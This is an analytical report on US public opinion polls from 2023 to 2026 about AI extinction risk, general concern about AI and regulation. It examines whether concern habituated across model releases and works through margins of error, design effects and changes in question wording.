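# Public opinion on AI extinction risk and regulation across successive model releases, 2023 to 2026

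## What the polls measure and how two polls can be compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of American opinion polls in the spring of 2023. That March, OpenAI launched GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public, and more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large-scale AI systems. Some researchers believe that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and within weeks of the letter pollsters were asking the public how much they shared that fear. Pollsters have kept asking, along with broader questions about whether AI worries people and whether government should regulate it. Companies have since released new models every few months, and the launch of a leading model has become routine news.

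Concern about AI extinction risk, and with it support for regulation, may have fallen, held steady or risen since the alarm of 2023 as new models were released. Finding out which requires polls that put the same question to a fresh sample at different dates. It also requires calculating whether the difference between two results is larger than sampling error would explain, because two samples from an unchanged public will almost never give the same figure.

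### What habituation would predict

The polls measure at least three different things. Extinction concern is the share of people who answer "very" or "somewhat" when YouGov (2026) asks how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". General concern is worry about AI overall, with no mention of extinction. Pew Research Center measures it in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) by asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. On regulation, YouGov offers a scale from "much more regulated" to "much less regulated", while other pollsters use forced choice, in which respondents pick one of two described policies.

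The habituation hypothesis holds that each new AI advance alarms people less than the last because they have grown used to such advances. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that after some initial shock most people had got used to the AI they had, and that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". But he was describing amazement, which can fade while worry stays. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, rejected the premise that people have got used to AI, arguing that they have found ways to ignore most of what it can do and tell themselves they are used to it.

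Steady concern after a model release could mean that people have grown used to such releases or that they did not notice the latest one. TIME observed that many mainstream news sites did not mention OpenAI's o3 model in the weeks after its announcement in December 2024, so if concern did not change that winter, inattention would explain it just as well as habituation would.

Habituation ought to show most clearly in concern about extinction. Extinction has not happened, so each uneventful release gives respondents another reason to discount the risk. If they do, the share who are concerned should drift down from its April 2023 level, and any jump after a release should be smaller than the one before. General concern is a weaker test because it also covers jobs, faked videos and privacy, and those problems can grow as AI spreads. Habituation alone would make general concern fall, or at least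 level off after the first shock, but a rise might only mean that other worries had grown by more than habituation had reduced concern.

The habituation hypothesis is weakest as a predictor of support for regulation. People who aren't alarmed by aircraft or medicines still want them regulated, so support for regulating AI could hold steady even if the public were completely habituated to it. Steady support is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, though a fall would count in its favor.

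A flat trend is the hardest result to interpret. Nothing may have affected opinion, or habituation may have offset the effect of more frightening news. Each wave (round of interviewing) also reaches different people, so the trend can't show how any one person's views changed. If 45% are concerned at two dates, they may be the same sort of people both times, or one group may have become less concerned while another became more so.

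### The four pollsters

Few polls have tracked opinion on AI over a long period. Our World in Data, in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026), noted that most surveys cover only a single date. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, knew of no American tracker comparable to a German project that questioned 1,000 people a month between 2020 and 2024. This slightly understates the American evidence, because Pew had already asked its concerned-or-excited question in four successive years. Still, only four organisations have asked Americans about AI often enough, and in similar enough terms, to provide much evidence on habituation.

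YouGov, a commercial polling and market research firm based in Britain, polls for clients such as CBS News and publishes its own AI surveys. Its recent AI surveys cover adult citizens, while its short daily polls cover all adults. Both draw on volunteers. Pew Research Center, which gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, takes no policy positions and interviews adults from a panel that it recruits at random. Gallup works with Bentley University in Massachusetts on a yearly survey of attitudes to business, which has included questions on AI since 2023. The respondents are adults from Gallup's own panel. According to Bentley University, Gallup recruits this panel by random telephone dialling and from lists of addresses.

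The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) buys voter polls from outside firms and wants a particular result from politicians. In *New Poll*, a release about a January 2024 poll, AIPI said its core mission was to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, and described the need for an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI now describes itself as an independent research organisation, and its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying non-profit. An interested party therefore chose the questions, though that does not make the figures false.

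The four also differ in sampling method. For a probability panel, the pollster recruits people chosen at random; in an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, and the pollster weights their answers afterwards to resemble the population. Of the AI opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples. Pew Research Center uses a probability panel. According to its *Methodology* (2026), it mails a letter and a small payment to randomly chosen addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. In the panel's recruitment surveys, 12% responded; 74% of those whom Pew then invited agreed to join; 40% of the joiners were still active in June 2026; and 86% of the members approached for that month's survey completed it. Multiplied together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%. Pew chooses at random whom to approach, but who answers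 still depends a great deal on willingness to take part.

Even so, random recruitment seems to help. Pew Research Center (2023) put six online samples through the same weighting, and the opt-in samples were on average about twice as far from the benchmark figures as those from probability panels. Pew runs a probability panel itself, so it has an interest in this result. The finding also concerns levels more than trends. If an opt-in panel always contains somewhat too many worried people, it will overstate concern at every date, and the error will largely drop out when one wave is subtracted from another. A bias that shifts between waves would distort the trend, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether that has happened.

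### The margin of error and the design effect

The margin of error is, as Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, explain, the range within which the true answer probably falls. Pollsters set it so that about 95 of 100 such samples would come within that distance of the truth. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people it is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

which is largest when *p* is one half. Hence Bentley University gives Gallup's 2024 margin as ±2.1 points for answers near 50% but only ±1.3 for answers near 10% or 90%.

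Real samples need weighting. If a poll has reached too few young men, each young man in it counts for more than one person, and members of groups that are too numerous count for less. YouGov's survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026 interviewed 1,099 adult citizens, and their weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so that the answers of one respondent could count almost a hundred times as much as those of another. Such a sample carries less information than its size suggests. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the sampling variance, and the usual approximation is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. (The approximation assumes that the weights have little to do with the answers.) YouGov's weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives

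design effect = 1 + 0.809² ≈ 1.65

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.25 × 1.65 / 1,099 ) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

YouGov's published margin of error includes the design effect, without which it would be 3.0 percentage points. After weighting, the 1,099 interviews were about as precise as a simple random sample of 660. CBS News (2026) prints the same formula under its own YouGov poll, with 1.96 × 0.5 rounded up to 1.

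The design effect can also be estimated from a published margin of error. AIPI gave a margin of ±5.1 points for its January 2024 poll of 1,021 voters. If that margin allows for weighting, the design effect was about 2.8, and the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 370 people. Two polls of about a thousand people can therefore differ considerably in precision.

### Comparing two polls

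When two polls are independent, their sampling variances add, so the margin for the change between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For two polls like YouGov's:

√( 3.8² + 3.8² ) ≈ 5.4 points.

Two such polls must differ by about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A measured fall of 4 points is compatible with no real change and also with a real fall of 9, so a pair of small polls can't prove either that concern held or that it dropped. A very large first poll only partly reduces the margin. YouGov's first reading, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), covered 20,810 adults and had a margin under 1 point if the weights varied about as much as in 2026. Compared with a later wave of 1,099, the margin for the change is still 3.9 points, nearly all of it from the smaller poll.

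| Pollster | People interviewed | Panel | Recent wave | Margin | Change needed between two such waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | adult citizens | opt-in | 1,099, spring 2026 | ±3.8 | 5.4 points |
| Pew Research Center | adults | probability | 3,488, June 2026 | ±1.8 | 2.5 points |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | adults | probability | 3,270, May 2026 | ±2.1 (2024 wave) | 3.0 points |
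| AIPI | likely voters | web panels | 1,007, June 2026 | ±4.2 | 5.9 points |

The rule covers a change in one share, such as the share of people who are concerned. A gap between two shares in the same poll is less certain, because a sample with too many worried people will usually have too few unworried ones. In an election example from Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, each candidate's share has a margin of 3 points, the lead has a margin of about 6, and a change in the lead from one poll to the next has a margin of about 8. Anyone who tracks the gap between "concerned" and "excited" over time needs the last of these margins. Margins are also larger for subgroups. YouGov's spring 2026 survey had 283 respondents under 30, so the margin for them is roughly ±7.5 points and the threshold for a change is more than 10.

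In a longer series, picking out the highest and lowest readings after the fact and testing the gap between them will often show a significant change when opinion hasn't moved. If YouGov ran ten waves of this size while opinion stayed the same, the highest and lowest readings would typically differ by about 6 points, more than the 5.4 that counts as a significant change between two polls chosen in advance. Pew recommends looking at many polls together instead. A gradual drift across several waves can be good evidence of a trend even if no two consecutive polls differ significantly.

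### Changes that are not changes of opinion

A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error. CBS News states under its poll that the margin leaves out, among other things, bias in who joins a panel or answers a given survey. The margin also leaves out the effects of changes to the survey itself, and pollsters change their surveys a good deal over three years.

YouGov's first extinction poll asked about extinction after a question that quoted the open letter's fears of "profound risks". Following criticism, YouGov asked again a week later. It moved the question about the letter to later in the survey, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, skipped the concern question for people who thought extinction by AI impossible, and interviewed adult citizens instead of all adults. Extinction concern was 46% both times. This suggests that the changes together made little difference,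 but some may have raised the figure while others lowered it, so the two polls can't isolate the effect of question order.

In the same two polls, support for the proposed pause in AI development was 69% in the first and 61% among the third of the second sample who saw identical wording. That eight-point gap is slightly larger than chance would readily produce with a group that small. The polls also differed in the number of days since the letter, the preceding questions and the population surveyed, and the data can't show which of these differences mattered. By spring 2026 the extinction question had moved again, to the end of 30 published questions, some way after a list of harms that included deep fakes and weapons.

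The answer options also affect whether two polls can be compared. In January 2024, AIPI reported that 73% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue for them and 27% a less important one, with nobody undecided. In June 2026, according to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 74% of likely voters expected AI to become more important, 15% expected it to become less important and 11% were not sure. The overall share expecting AI to become more important barely changed, but the share among people who took a side rose from 73% to 83%. Either comparison could be the right one, depending on what undecided voters did in the 2024 poll.

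AIPI also changed its polling supplier. YouGov conducted AIPI's founding poll, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). The June 2026 survey used web panels that AIPI does not name and weighted respondents partly by whether they had passed attention checks. Different volunteers or weights can shift a result by themselves, as can a different population. In the June sample, 95% said they had voted in 2024, so it is a poor match for Pew's or Gallup's samples of all adults.

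Some changes of method do little to distort comparisons between polls, and sometimes their effect can be bounded. Pew's panel answered entirely online until June 2024, but Pew Research Center (2026) includes some telephone interviews. In the June 2026 wave, 126 of 3,488 respondents answered by telephone. Even if people were 10 points more likely to report concern online than to an interviewer, adding the telephone interviews would change the overall result by less than half a point before weighting.

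## YouGov: concern that AI will end the human race

Among the questions that pollsters have repeated since 2023, YouGov's question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" comes closest to measuring fear of extinction. The answers run from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", with "not sure" as a fifth option. The wording has barely changed, from "AI" in the 2023 polls to "artificial intelligence (AI)" in surveys since March 2024. The question does not separate people who are concerned because extinction seems likely from those who are concerned because it would be terrible, however unlikely. This ambiguity affects the level of concern in every poll but should affect the trend much less.

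YouGov put the question to national samples at least eight times between April 2023 and April 2026.

| Interviews | Sample | Very | Somewhat | Concerned | Unconcerned | Not sure | Concerned, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% | 40% | 13% | 53% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% | – | – | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% | 47% | 11% | 48% |
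| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% | 44% | 16% | 47% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | – | 36% | – | – | – |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% | 49% | 15% | 43% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% | – | – | – |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% | 38% | 18% | 54% |

"Unconcerned" combines "not very" and "not at all" concerned. The last column shows concerned respondents as a percentage of everyone who offered an opinion. A dash marks a figure missing from YouGov's article on that wave.

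### The fall and the recovery

Concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in December 2024, a decline YouGov noted when it reported the later figure. The two polls in between found 43% and 39%, which suggests the decline was gradual. The 10-point fall from April 2023 exceeds its margin of error of about 4.1 points. The 7-point fall from November 2023 also exceeds its margin, which is 4.9 points if the weights in that poll varied about as much as in 2026. The last drop, from 39% to 36%, is well within its margin of 5.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

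Readings of 46%, 43%, 39% and 36% show the decline in concern that the habituation hypothesis predicts. Concern was still only 37% in March 2025, which YouGov (2025) called "little changed".

Concern then rose to 43% in late June 2025, six points more than in March (YouGov, 2025). That rise is borderline, because the margin of error for the change is 5.7 points and YouGov publishes whole numbers, so the measured difference could be anything from 5 to 7. The next wave is much stronger evidence of a recovery. YouGov's *AI* (2026) found 45% in a new sample, 8 points above March 2025, and the margin for that change is 5.5 points.

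Measuring a recovery from the lowest wave exaggerates it. A test that uses all the long surveys together avoids this. Call each wave's share *p*, its standard error *s* (the margin divided by 1.96), and the average share *m*, weighted by precision. Then add up

( *p* − *m* )² / *s*²

over the waves. For the five surveys from March 2024 to spring 2026 *m* is 40.1%, and the sum is

0.3 + 4.0 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 6.4 = 15.0.

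If opinion had not changed, five such polls would give a total above 9.5 only one time in 20, and a total of 15 or more about one time in 200. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the change after March 2024, whichever wave is used as the starting point.

Measured concern was nearly unchanged over the full three years, at 46% in April 2023 and 45% in spring 2026. The margin of error for that comparison is 3.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. The share who were "very concerned" was 19% at the start, reached a low of 14% in March 2025, and was 18% at the end.

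### People who are not sure

Between 11% and 18% of respondents chose "not sure", enough to distort the trend. From November 2023 to March 2024, the concerned share fell from 43% to 39%, but the unconcerned share also fell, from 47% to 44%, while "not sure" rose from 11% to 16%. Among people with an opinion, the concerned share barely changed, from 48% to 47%, so this part of the decline mostly reflects more people choosing "not sure".

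The earlier drop in concern looks more substantial when undecided respondents are excluded. Between April and November 2023, the unconcerned share rose from 40% to 47%, and concern among people with an opinion fell by nearly 6 points, against a margin of error of about 3 points. YouGov used the same format both times, a short daily poll of adults, so this is the clearest evidence of falling concern in the series.

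The recovery is also larger. Concern among people with an opinion rose 11 points, from 43% in March 2025 to 54% a year later, more than the 6 points needed for significance. The unconcerned share fell from 49% to 38% over the same year.

Leaving out undecided respondents assumes that they would split like everyone else if pressed, and nobody knows whether they would. "Not sure" is also a reasonable answer to a question on which researchers disagree. After three years of news about AI, a larger share of the public gave that answer in spring 2026 than in April 2023 or any other earlier wave with a published figure.

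### An awkward starting point

YouGov first asked the question on 3 April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause, so it has no baseline from before the letter. Its second April poll dropped the introduction describing the letter's fears and still found 46% concerned. But that poll also came within weeks of the letter, so both may have caught a peak in concern.

If they did, some of the fall in 2023 came from one story fading, which would produce the same downward slope as habituation. Once a story has faded, though, concern should settle at its usual level, whereas habituation should keep lowering it as each new model appears. Neither would produce a rise of 8 points in a year unless something else was pushing concern up.

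The choice of baseline changes the size of the three-year result:

- From April 2023 to spring 2026, concern fell by 1 point, and the margin for the change is 3.9.
- From November 2023, it rose by 2 points, with a margin of 4.7.
- From March 2024, it rose by 6 points, with a margin of 5.4.

Among people with an opinion, concern rose by 1, 6 or 7 points, depending on the baseline, and the last two rises are larger than their margins of error. No baseline shows a significant fall. Whether concern held steady or rose depends on whether April 2023 was a normal month, and the date of the letter is a good reason to think it was not.

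### From a daily poll to a long survey

Between November 2023 and March 2024, YouGov made three changes at once. It asked this question of adult citizens instead of all adults, moved it from a short daily poll to a long survey, and placed it at the end. The question is the last of 19 in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the results file for March 2024, the last of 10 in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the last of 30 in spring 2026. These counts exclude questions that YouGov asked but did not report, of which there were 62 in 2024, 103 in 2025 and 55 in 2026.

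Leaving out non-citizens can't have mattered much. They are fewer than one adult in ten, so even if they were 20 points more concerned than citizens, excluding them would lower the total by less than 2 points. YouGov also changed its weighting after the 2024 election, lowering the target share of Democrats from 33% to 31% and raising that of Republicans from 31% to 32%. If concern differed by 20 points between the parties, this would shift the total by less than half a point.

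The effect of the longer questionnaire is harder to bound, but YouGov happened to run something close to an experiment. Over eight days in March 2024, it asked three separate samples whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. This question came sixth in the survey that also asked about extinction, after one about how much respondents knew about AI. It came first in YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

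| Interviews | Position of the question | Negative | Not sure | Negative, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March 2024 | sixth | 42% | 13% | 48% |
| 15–18 March 2024 | first | 47% | 7% | 50% |
| 18–21 March 2024 | first | 44% | 9% | 48% |

The differences between the negative shares are within the margin of error. The 6-point gap between "not sure" shares of 13% and 7% exceeds the margin of about 3.4 points for shares that small. People who have just said they know little about AI may be more willing to say they can't judge its effects, though the surveys also differed in other ways. The three results are nearly the same when "not sure" responses are excluded.

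The method changed in the same survey that had the unusually high share of "not sure" answers on extinction. A new questionnaire can produce a drop like the one from 43% to 39% without any change in opinion, and the column that excludes the undecided is the better guide across that break. Because of the break, comparisons among the long surveys deserve the most weight. In those surveys, concern went from 39% to 36% and 37%, then to 43% and 45%.

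Even those surveys asked the extinction question after different lead-ins. In March 2024 it followed a question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, and in March 2025 one about job losses among friends and family. In spring 2026 it followed a question about whether to trust military leaders or AI systems with decisions on deadly force, a grimmer lead-in that may have added something to the 45%. But the preceding question can't fully explain the higher result, since the March 2024 lead-in was also about powerful AI and the result was 39%.

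Some of the measured concern may have little to do with being asked about AI. YouGov has also asked about the end of the human race through "a technology", without naming one, and found 41% concerned and 45% unconcerned, close to the figures for AI. Anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will, so the slightly lower level of concern suggests that these answers are not careful estimates of risk.

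### The wave of September 2026

YouGov reported a further wave in mid-September 2026. The summary of *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023. It gives no national figure, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. If liberals are 25% to 30% of adults and views outside the two groups did not change, national concern would be 4 to 5 points above its 2023 level, or between 47% and 51%, depending on which 2023 wave YouGov used. That would be 2 to 6 points higher than in spring 2026, a difference mostly within the margin of error for two polls of this size.

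The timing matters because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a public warning about extinction. An article published within days of that warning may be based on earlier interviews. YouGov's results on AI and employment, for example, are dated 24 April 2024, more than five weeks after the interviews. The September wave is therefore weak evidence on the effect of the resignation, and a rise in it could just as well continue the rise that began in 2025. YouGov did interview people after the warning, on 18–21 September, for The Economist. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how serious people think the risks of AI are, not how concerned they are that AI will end the human race.

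### AI's effect on society

YouGov has asked about AI's effect on society more often than about extinction, always offering the same five answers from "very positive" to "very negative", plus "not sure".

| Interviews | Sample of adult citizens | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–21 March 2024 (average of three surveys) | 3,284 | 29% | 44% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 35% | 34% |
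| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 30% | 40% |
| 23–25 April 2025 | 1,100 | 36% | 41% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 26% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 31% | 46% |

The negative share fell from an average of 44% across three surveys in March 2024 to 34% in December 2024, then rose 13 points by June 2025. The March average has a margin of error of about 2.3 points because it combines three surveys, and the 10-point fall to December was well above the 4.6 points needed for significance. YouGov's June 2025 article said the share had "steadily increased" since December, which is accurate for those dates but measures the rise from a low point. In spring 2026 the share was 2 points above the March 2024 average, which is not a detectable change.

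The positive share has changed less steadily. In YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), from late April, 36% expected good effects, the same as in December, although the negative share had already risen by 7 points. Two months later the positive share was 26%. Most of the worsening in 2025 therefore came between April and June. Before that, the public was mainly becoming more divided.

Both series reached their lowest point in the December 2024 survey, but the two lows are not independent evidence of a dip, because the same 1,110 people answered both questions. If that sample happened to include too many AI enthusiasts, both figures would be low together. In a new sample in March 2025, extinction concern was still at its low of 37%, while negative views of AI's effect on society had already risen to 40%. Two samples therefore support the dip in extinction concern, but only one supports the depth of the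 dip in the society series.

YouGov's most recent poll is *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), a daily question from 5 November. It returns to the short format of the 2023 extinction polls, so its result can't simply be added to the trend from the long surveys.

The society question gives a rough test of whether using AI makes people more positive about it. In March 2025, YouGov found that 17% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a negative effect on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. Weekly users grew from 28% of the public then to 37% in spring 2026. If each group's views had stayed the same, this growth would have lowered the overall negative share by about 3 points, but it rose by 6. New users may be less keen on AI than early adopters, but weekly users as a group also became more negative, with 27% expecting a negative effect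 by June 2025.

People who used AI more often were initially more worried about extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age confounds this comparison, since younger people both used AI more and worried more about extinction. Still, if familiarity calmed people, one would expect those more familiar with AI to be less worried.

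### What rose along with extinction concern, and what did not

The recovery of extinction concern did not come from a growing belief that AI will eventually become more intelligent than people. In the same YouGov surveys, 58% of respondents in March 2024, 60% in March 2025 and 54% in spring 2026 thought this was likely or had already happened. Over the year in which extinction concern rose by 8 points, this belief fell by 6, slightly more than sampling error would explain. People can fear AI without expecting it to become more intelligent than they are, especially if they expect others to misuse it or nobody to supervise it.

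YouGov asked how concerned people were about fifteen possible harms from AI. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share "very concerned" about a decline of human oversight in decision-making rose from 47% to 57%, and the share very concerned about worsening mental health problems rose from 33% to 43%. Each respondent in 2026 saw only ten of the fifteen harms, which left about 730 answers per harm and a margin of error of about 6 points for the change. Both rises exceed that margin. The shares very concerned about the replacement of human jobs (48% to 45%) and harmful weapons (42% to 44%) did not change detectably.

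General concern about AI hardly moved while concern about extinction dipped and recovered. The same surveys let people choose any of ten words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. In March 2024, 49% chose "concerned", compared with 46% in December 2024 and 47% in both March 2025 and spring 2026. In the three spring surveys, 22%, 22% and 23% chose "scared".

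## Pew: more concerned than excited

YouGov's extinction series has no reading from before the alarm of spring 2023, but Pew Research Center has measured Americans' general concern about AI every year since November 2021, a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Each survey uses a sample from Pew's probability panel and asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Pew varies which of the two one-sided answers comes first and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. It offers no "not sure" option, and at most 2% skip the question, so the undecided people who complicate YouGov's trend must be choosing one of Pew's three answers, most likely "equally concerned and excited".

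The full series comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Interviews | More concerned than excited | Equally | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

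Pew Research Center wrote in its article on the latest wave that Americans had "grown more concerned about AI over time". Concern did rise 15 points over the whole period, but all of that rise had happened by August 2023. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) reports that the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Since 2023 the ratio has moved between 4.6 and 5.8, but only because the excited share is so small that a one-point change shifts it noticeably.

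### One jump, after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew began its 2022 interviews twelve days later, when many people had not yet tried the chatbot, so the 38% who were more concerned than excited that December is close to a pre-ChatGPT baseline. The next wave began eight months after the launch and four and a half months after GPT-4. Between the two waves, the concerned share rose by 14 points, while the middle group shrank by 10 and the excited group by 5. If both samples were as precise as the one from 2026, a change of 2.5 points would have been statistically significant.

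Those eight months included ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the open letter and further warnings from researchers. Pew has no survey results from within that period, so its surveys can't separate their effects on the 14-point increase. Some of the increase may also have come from people forming an opinion for the first time. In December 2022, 15% of adults had heard nothing about AI, and for them "equally concerned and excited" was the natural answer.

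Pew changed the question's wording once, before the jump in concern. The 2021 version began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Concern was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new, so the change probably mattered little, unless it cancelled out a real shift during 2022. The excited share fell that year from 18% to 15%, slightly more than sampling error would explain. Either enthusiasm was already fading before ChatGPT or the new wording led fewer people to say they were excited.

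### The plateau

The share more concerned than excited has been 52%, 51%, 50% and 52% since 2023. If the two earlier waves were as precise as the latest, the test applied to YouGov's long surveys gives a total of about 3.7, and it would take 7.8 to make it implausible that opinion stayed the same. Pew also measures the change from 2023 to 2026 more precisely than YouGov does. Its data are consistent with a fall or rise of about 2.5 points, whereas YouGov's margin for its three-year change in extinction concern was 3.9.

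Concern that stayed level after one shock is consistent with habituation, but also with a public that made up its mind in 2023 and saw no reason to change it.

If habituation works through use, people who use AI more should worry less, and they do. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025, 42% of adults who interacted with AI several times a day or more were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who did so less than several times a week. But worried people may avoid AI. The low-use group also shrank only from 44% of adults in December 2022 to 38% in June 2025. That change would have lowered the national share who were more concerned than excited by about one point, but the share rose by 12 points over the same period.

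### Whether the question can register stronger worry

The question offers no stronger answer than "more concerned than excited," so a person who was uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now is counted the same way in both waves. With half the public already in that group, the flat trend might hide growing fear.

Pew's question is still sensitive to a general drift toward worry, and there has been no large one since 2023. This assumes that people's balance of concern over excitement follows a bell curve, and that they choose the worried answer once theirs passes a certain line. With 52% past it, the line is close to the middle of the curve, where people are most densely packed. If everyone became more worried by a tenth of a standard deviation, the concerned share would rise from 52% to 56%, which samples of Pew's size would detect. The same shift would add less than 2 points if 90% were already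 concerned.

The bell curve may be wrong, however. If most of the 37% in the middle are firmly ambivalent, few people are close to the line, and a moderate drift in opinion would move few across it. A March 2026 telephone poll by Quinnipiac University, one of five surveys that Roser compares, gives a hint of this. In that poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% expected it to do more good. The pessimistic share is barely larger than Pew's concerned group, while the optimistic share is almost four times Pew's excited group. Expecting harm or good is not the same as being concerned or excited, but many people in Pew's middle group seem to lean toward optimism when they have to take a side.

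Pew's question would also miss fear that deepened only among people who were already concerned, or equal increases in concern and excitement. Only a graded scale, asked repeatedly, would detect the first. An Ipsos poll in October 2026 used a graded scale, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good", but a single poll can't show a trend. The better evidence on intensity is still YouGov's finding that the share of people "very concerned" about extinction rose from 14% to 18% between March 2025 and spring 2026.

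### What moved while the total stayed level

The share of adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times. A fall in the number of undecided people explains little of the rise, since the share expecting fewer jobs also rose among those with an opinion, from 77% to 83%. The increase was largest among adults under 30.

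Answers to two other questions in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) changed between August 2024 and June 2025. The share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives rose from 55% to 61%. But the share who thought they would never trust AI with important decisions fell from 63% to 54%, while "not sure" rose from 23% to 33% and the share who expected to trust AI stayed at 13%. This is some evidence that attitudes softened, even though the overall share more concerned than excited held steady.

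The same survey, of 5,023 adults, asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits to society separately. Of those surveyed, 57% rated the risks high or very high, 25% rated the benefits that way, and 15% rated both as high. Only 50% were more concerned than excited, so at least 7% saw high risks without being more concerned than excited. Pew lists no earlier date for either rating, so neither shows a trend. If Pew repeats the ratings, the share calling the risks "very high", 25% in this survey, would provide the measure of intensity that its main question lacks.

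Respondents also expected AI to weaken human abilities:

| Ability | AI will make people worse | AI will make people better |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% |

People who hold these views have reasons for concern unrelated to extinction, and daily contact with AI could strengthen those concerns. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 40% of respondents expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive effect, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

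### Extinction and loss of control

Pew appears never to have asked Americans a multiple-choice question about AI causing human extinction or escaping human control. Its published questions on control are about people's say over AI in their own lives. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew keeps its questions at "a broad attitudinal level" because many respondents rarely think about AI. She was explaining why Pew avoids technical terms, but it may have left out extinction for the same reason.

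Loss of control does come up when people answer in their own words. In June 2025 Pew asked 1,515 respondents who had rated the risks as high or very high for their main reason, and sorted the replies into categories. The most common, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections. Another 18% wrote about the accuracy of information, 17% about human control of AI, 11% about misuse such as scams, and 9% about job losses. The control category combined "AI taking over" (9%) and "No control over AI" (8%), and there was no category for extinction.

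Pew asked the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high to give a reason. As a share of all adults, about 5% volunteered a fear of AI taking over, and about 10% volunteered some fear about control. Two weeks later, YouGov asked directly about the end of the human race and found 43% concerned. The two results are compatible because many people will agree that a named danger concerns them even if it isn't the first they would name, and 16% of those Pew asked for a reason wrote nothing. Pew's control category also covers more than runaway machines. To illustrate it, Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

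Yam also told 80,000 Hours that "a notable share" of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), but gave no figure. People who got their idea of dangerous AI from films had it long before any current model existed, and a new release would give them little reason to revise it.

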